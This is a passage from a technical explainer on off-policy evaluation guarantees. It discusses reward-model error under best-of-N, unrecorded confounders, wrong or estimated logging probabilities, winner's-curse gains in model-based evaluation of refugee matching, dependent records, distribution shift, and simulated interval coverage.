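A divergence limit does restrict the last term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a policy is at most √d2 times the root-mean-square error under π₀. Huang and colleagues use a version of this inequality in their proof. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.1, the average error could be as large as 0.29 for best-of-16 and 0.57 for best-of-64. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, so it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Measuring the error on reference responses requires human ratings that were not used to train the reward model.

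Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this problem because their log contains true outcomes. They use the score only to pick the response, and their bound is on how often the final answer is correct. With a large enough log, the bound would hold even if the score were useless. But a correct answer to a mathematics problem can come with a confusing explanation, which the bound does not cover.

For a chatbot, people can also rate the new model's answers directly. With 1,000 independent ratings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower confidence bound that is 0.039 below the average rating. This doesn't require importance weights or a reward model, but the ratings must not have influenced the choice of model. The bound applies to people like the raters, judging answers under the same conditions.

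A single score may not capture what people want. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, the Bradley–Terry model can't represent their preferences, and ranking policies by expected score no longer makes sense. Huang and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats by more than a small margin in direct comparison. They prove that in this setting, good coverage of one such policy isn't enough to find one, and the data must also cover some of its rivals.

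## How can the guarantee be false, and how often is it?

A guarantee with failure probability δ can be false because the logged data are unrepresentative by chance, which makes it fail with probability at most δ. It can also be false because an assumption behind the calculation is wrong, and then the true failure rate can be anything up to 100%. More data doesn't help in the second case, because it narrows the interval without moving it towards the true return.

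### What share of the returned policies are bad?

The baseline guarantee limits how often an algorithm returns a bad policy, counting all the logs it might have received. A user who has just received a policy wants to know something else, namely how likely a returned policy is to be bad. Suppose an algorithm returns a policy on 10% of logs, answers "No Solution Found" on the rest, and returns a bad policy on 4% of logs. A 5% guarantee holds, yet 40% of the returned policies are bad. In general,

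Pr(bad, given returned) = Pr(returned and bad) / Pr(returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned)

With δ at 0.05, if the algorithm returns a policy on half of all logs, at most 10% of those policies are bad. If it returns one on 5% of logs or fewer, all of them could be bad without violating the guarantee.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests many ideas. Suppose it has 100 candidate policies, each with its own log, and only ten would improve on the current rule. If the test passes half of those ten and 5% of the other 90, then on average five good and 4.5 bad candidates pass, so 47% of the approved policies are not improvements. This assumes that the test's error rate is the full 5% allowed. Conservative bounds have a lower error rate, as in the 2015 experiments of Thomas and colleagues, so a smaller share of the approvals is bad.

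Repeating the safety test until a policy passes raises the chance of accepting a policy that is worse than the old one. Radi and colleagues use fresh data for each test, but their procedure keeps training and testing until a policy passes. If ten successive policies are all slightly worse than the old one and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

Some methods control the error rate on the user's own log, though they predict single rewards instead of a policy's return. An ordinary 95% prediction interval contains the next reward 95% of the time on average over logs, but the rate could be lower on a particular log. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs intervals whose rate on the user's own log is at least 95%, except on a fraction δ of logs. For comparison, when a standard method sets its 95% interval using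 1,000 records, an older result guarantees only that the interval misses at most 8.9% of rewards, instead of 5%, on 95% of logs. A confidence interval for a return has no such rate on a given log, because it either contains the return or doesn't.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Importance weighting corrects for the reasons behind a logged decision only if the log records them. In the tutoring example, strong students score 0.9 on average after a worked example and struggling students 0.5, so the policy of giving everyone a worked example has a return of 0.70. Suppose human tutors now choose the help. They can tell which students are strong but don't record it, and they give worked examples to 80% of the strong students and 20% of the struggling ones.

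Half of all students get a worked example, so an analyst would use 0.5 as the logging probability. The weighted estimate converges to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is 0.12 too high. With a million records, a 95% lower bound would be close to 0.82 and would be false on practically every log. If the tutors had favoured struggling students instead, the estimate would have been 0.58, so the direction of the error depends on which students the tutors favour.

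The best repair is to let a computer choose at random with known probabilities, as the original tutoring service does. If that is impossible, the analyst can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. Suppose that, given everything that influenced the decision, an action's true probability was never more than Γ times the probability used in the weights. The weighted estimate then counts each reward at most Γ times as heavily as it should. For non-negative rewards,

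J(π) ≥ (lower bound computed from the log) / Γ

In the example, Γ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so from an estimate of 0.82 the analyst can conclude only that the return is at least about 0.51. The analyst can't work out Γ from the log and has to rely on knowledge of how the tutors work, but can report the value of Γ at which the conclusion fails. If a candidate's lower bound is 0.56 and the current rule is known to return 0.51, the improvement is no longer certain once Γ exceeds 1.10, as it would if a hidden cause raised an action's probability from 0.20 to 0.23.

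### Wrong or estimated probabilities

Recorded probabilities can be wrong even when computers make the decisions. Suppose the service records probabilities of 0.5 for hints, 0.2 for worked examples and 0.3 for videos, but a software fault replaces some videos with worked examples, so that each of these two occurs 25% of the time. For the candidate that uses hints, worked examples and videos with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted estimate then converges to 0.71 instead of 0.61.

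Checking the average importance weight would catch this fault. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) notes that the weights average 1 if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate takes. Here they average 1.13, with a standard error of about 0.01 over 10,000 decisions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But an average of 1 wouldn't prove that the probabilities are right, because errors in opposite directions for different students can cancel.

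When nobody recorded the probabilities, the learner has to estimate them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* works out what this costs for methods that guarantee a loss of at most ζ relative to the baseline. The learner estimates the baseline by counting how often each action follows each state. The failure probability then rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, and the allowed loss grows from ζ to

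ζ + (2R / (1 − γ)) √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of trajectories, and the learner chooses δ′. The extra term shrinks as the log grows, but slowly. For a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, it is about 5 with 10,000 trajectories, although no return in the SPIBB grid exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories. In the paper's experiments, replacing the true baseline with an estimate made little difference to performance, so the formula is probably far too pessimistic.

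Pure importance weighting is more sensitive to errors in the logging probabilities than doubly robust estimation, which starts from a model's predictions and uses weights only to correct them. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. The importance-weighted estimate was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of settings when the logging probabilities were exact, and in 37% to 63% of settings when they were estimated. Doubly robust estimates were almost unaffected. Li warns that the simulated behaviour policy was hard to estimate, so the errors may be smaller with simpler real policies.

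Estimating the probabilities can also make the effective sample size misleading as a warning of large errors. With exact probabilities, a small effective sample size tended to accompany large errors. This pattern reversed with one of Li's models, which did not use the context and gave everyone the same probability of treatment. The median error was 3.7% of the true value in the quarter of settings with the lowest estimated effective sample size, and 34.9% in the quarter with the highest. The model did not capture the variation in the weights, so the estimated effective sample size was largest where the true probabilities were most extreme.

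Errors in an estimated behaviour policy affect confidence intervals as well as return estimates. The guarantees in *PERRY* assume a known behaviour policy, so they don't cover the cases in which the paper has to estimate it. Small errors in the estimated action probabilities multiply over long sequences. Using a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.20 at each of 50 steps changes a trajectory's weight by a factor of about 11. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) found that when the behaviour policy was estimated, the coverage of its bootstrap intervals deteriorated faster than the accuracy of its estimates.

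### Actions missing from the log

When rewards are non-negative, an action missing from the logged data can only lower a weighted estimate of a policy's return. The lower bound therefore stays valid, but an upper bound built from the same weighted rewards may be false. This can invalidate a guarantee that the policy is near-optimal, but not a guarantee that it does at least as well as a baseline.

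Suppose the service has never shown a video, and the candidate policy of always showing one would have a return of 0.9. Every logged decision has weight zero for that candidate, so its estimated return is zero, and an upper bound calculated carelessly from the estimate is close to zero. The service would then report too small a guaranteed gap between its chosen policy and the best candidate. Bounding the losses 1 − R instead gives the correct upper bound of 1. The service could also remove the candidate and claim near-optimality only among the rest.

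The error reverses direction if rewards are negative. If the service records points lost, so that scores run from −1 to 0, the same candidate gets an estimate of zero, the best possible score. Adding 1 to every reward before weighting prevents this. With self-normalised weights, the estimate can be too high or too low.

The average weight helps here too. If the log can't contain videos and a candidate shows them 10% of the time, the average weight is 0.9 instead of 1. The average weight can also reveal a problem that the effective sample size doesn't. In the earlier example of a log that happened to contain no videos, the usual formula gave an effective sample size of 10,000 when the true figure was four. The weights in that log average only 0.5, a clear sign of the problem.

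### Gains that exist only in the model

Many analysts fill in missing outcomes with a model that predicts the outcome of every action for every person. They choose the policy with the best predictions and report the predicted improvement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can lead them to report large gains that don't exist, even if they use separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

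Separate data removes the luck that comes from choosing and evaluating with the same noise. It doesn't remove errors that a model makes every time someone trains it. The expected value of a model-based estimate is

J(π̂) + average prediction error on the actions that π̂ chooses

and the search favours actions whose outcomes the model overpredicts. If a second model trained on new data makes the same mistakes, it will confirm the first.

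The first example is a treatment with a dose between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data on randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line through zero. The line's average squared error is only 0.003, because it is badly wrong for just 1% of doses. But the analyst uses it to choose a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. Fitting another line to fresh data gives the same prediction.

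A more flexible model may not help. In the second example, almost all refugees in the data went to location B rather than location A. Each person's outcome depends only on a personal characteristic, x, and not on the location. The model includes the right formula, but its training method shrinks the coefficients to keep them stable. With so little data from A, the method splits the effect of x evenly between a part that applies everywhere and a part that applies only in B. The model therefore predicts that people with a low x would do better in A and people with a high x in B. Assigning people to locations on this basis appears to bring a gain, and a model trained on separate data predicts nearly the same gain.

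Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise decisions and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation. Among those 53, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it, and four trained an evaluation model on separate data. Only nine of the 53 reported a confidence interval for the improvement.

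They also simulated the problem of matching refugees to American towns. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, and every location had a fixed number of places, so no assignment could change the expected employment rate. In each of 250 runs, an algorithm used a model trained on 33,000 refugees to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations. Model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%, which is within the range of 22% to 75% that earlier studies of real refugee matching had reported.

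The false gain was largest for boosted trees and more moderate for the other two model types. Evaluating with models trained on resampled data reduced it for boosted trees, removed most of it for one of the other types, and didn't reduce it for the third, a penalised regression. The simulation didn't test models trained on entirely new data, so the claim about separate data rests on the two theoretical examples.

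Importance weighting was right on average but too noisy to be useful, because it can use only the refugees whose historical location matched the algorithm's choice. With 43 locations of equal size, that would be about 23 of the 1,000.

The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can indicate a gain when there is none, but not that real refugee matching fails. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), from the group that proposed the original algorithm, re-evaluates that algorithm on real data with weighted methods. About 34% of the refugees had found work under the historical assignment. The table gives the estimated gains on the original data, in percentage points.

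| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 13.2 | none |
| Weights only | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Model corrected by weights | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Weights only, small locations pooled | 17.7 | 4.2 to 31.1 |
| Model corrected by weights, small locations pooled | 14.6 | 1.4 to 27.7 |

With pooling, the algorithm treats all locations with less than 1% of refugees as a single location and picks among them at random. This avoids very large weights but changes the policy. The weighted estimates are close to the model's, so the original gain was probably not just an artefact. Its size is still very uncertain, and two of the four intervals in the table include zero. The intervals also depend on the assumption that the historical assignments were as good as random, which the researchers base on their checks and on conversations with the resettlement agency.

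### Records that are not independent

Most of the bounds assume that logged decisions are independent. Suppose the 10,000 students come from 400 classes of 25, and the weighted rewards of two students in the same class have a correlation of 0.2 because they share a teacher. The variance of the average is then 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times what the formula for independent decisions gives. A lower bound based on Student's t with δ = 0.05 would fail on about 25% of logs, and a two-sided 95% interval would contain the return only 58% of the time. Averaging the weighted rewards within each class and treating the 400 averages as the data fixes this, provided the classes are independent of one another.

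Dependence also arises when the behaviour policy learns from earlier results. In the simulations of *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026), standard weighted and doubly robust 90% intervals, which are valid when the behaviour policy stays fixed, often contained the true average reward much less than 90% of the time. Intervals designed for learning algorithms can do better. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) tested such intervals at the 95% level, with 2,500 simulations in each of five environments. They contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time when the algorithm changed its probabilities smoothly and never let them get too small, and slightly less often in two environments with an algorithm that explored less and less.

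One person's treatment can also affect another person's outcome. Bansak and colleagues assume it doesn't. If an algorithm sent many refugees with the same skills to one town, they might compete for the same jobs, and this effect wouldn't appear in a log where such refugees were spread out. The analyst could instead treat whole towns as the units, but would then have far fewer units.

### Changes between logging and use

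All the bounds apply to the population and conditions that produced the log. In the tutoring example, half the students were struggling, and giving everyone a worked example had a return of 0.70. If 70% of next year's students are struggling, the return falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. A lower bound of 0.68, which was correct for the logged population, would then be false.

If only the mix of students changes and the service knows the new mix, it can reweight the log. It multiplies the weights of struggling students by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and those of strong students by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The new weights vary more, so the intervals usually get wider. Reweighting can't correct for a change in the exercises that would make the same student score differently.

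People running a service who don't know what will change can still allow for a certain amount of change. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's return changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is 0.2 in the example. Subtracting 0.2 from the lower bound keeps it valid, but the lowered bound would no longer show most improvements. A claimed improvement over the baseline requires subtracting twice as much, because the candidate's return may fall while the baseline's rises.

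Bansak and colleagues treat the refugees in the data as fixed, so their intervals account only for chance in where the agency sent each refugee. The refugees in the original data arrived in 2015 and 2016, and the intervals don't include uncertainty about how later arrivals would fare in a different job market.

### How often do 95% intervals contain the true return?

Researchers measure how often the guarantee is false by drawing many logs from a simulator in which they know the true return. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid in which falling off a cliff loses 50 points and every other step loses 1. The table compares its bootstrap, which generates new trajectories from an estimated model of the grid, with one that resamples whole logged trajectories. Each figure in the table comes from 100 logs.

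| Logged trajectories | Coverage, model-based | Average width | Coverage, whole trajectories | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

With 50 trajectories, the model-based intervals missed the true return on 28% of logs, even though they were very wide on average. A few extremely wide intervals probably raised the average, while many others were too narrow. On an easier problem, the same method's intervals covered the true return 89% to 95% of the time. With only 100 logs, a method whose true coverage is 95% could easily score 91% or 99%, so the small differences in the lower rows mean little.

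Li found that model-based 95% intervals had 89% coverage, as did weighted ones in settings with poor overlap between the candidate and the behaviour policy. In the main tests, no weight could exceed 50, and the behaviour policy gave every action some probability. Schweisthal and colleagues' intervals for best-of-256 sampling had coverage of 75% to 90%. Both results fit a pattern in which intervals that rely on large-sample approximations tend to cover the true value less often than their stated rate when the log contains little information about the candidate. Finite-sample bounds usually fail less often than their stated rate allows, and the truncated bound never failed in the gamma simulation.

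These tests check only some of the ways a guarantee can fail. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true return, so the logs usually come from a simulator with no hidden causes and no change between logging and use. Low coverage is a serious warning, because the method failed under favourable conditions. High coverage shows that the method handles sampling error in problems like the simulated one, but the guarantee could still be false if a hospital didn't record every reason for its decisions or a learned reward doesn't match what people want.

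Coverage also combines two kinds of error with different consequences. An interval that lies entirely above the true return can lead a service to adopt a harmful policy, while one that lies entirely below it may only delay an improvement. A method with 95% coverage could make all its errors in the harmful direction, so a user who relies on lower bounds needs to know how often the lower bound exceeds the true return. The tests usually evaluate a candidate fixed in advance, and coverage can be much worse for one chosen by a search.

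Checking the failure rate in real use would take many deployments. Even if every newly deployed policy met its guaranteed return, 59 deployments would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. The deployments would have to be independent and similar to the next one, and each would have to run long enough to measure the policy's return accurately.
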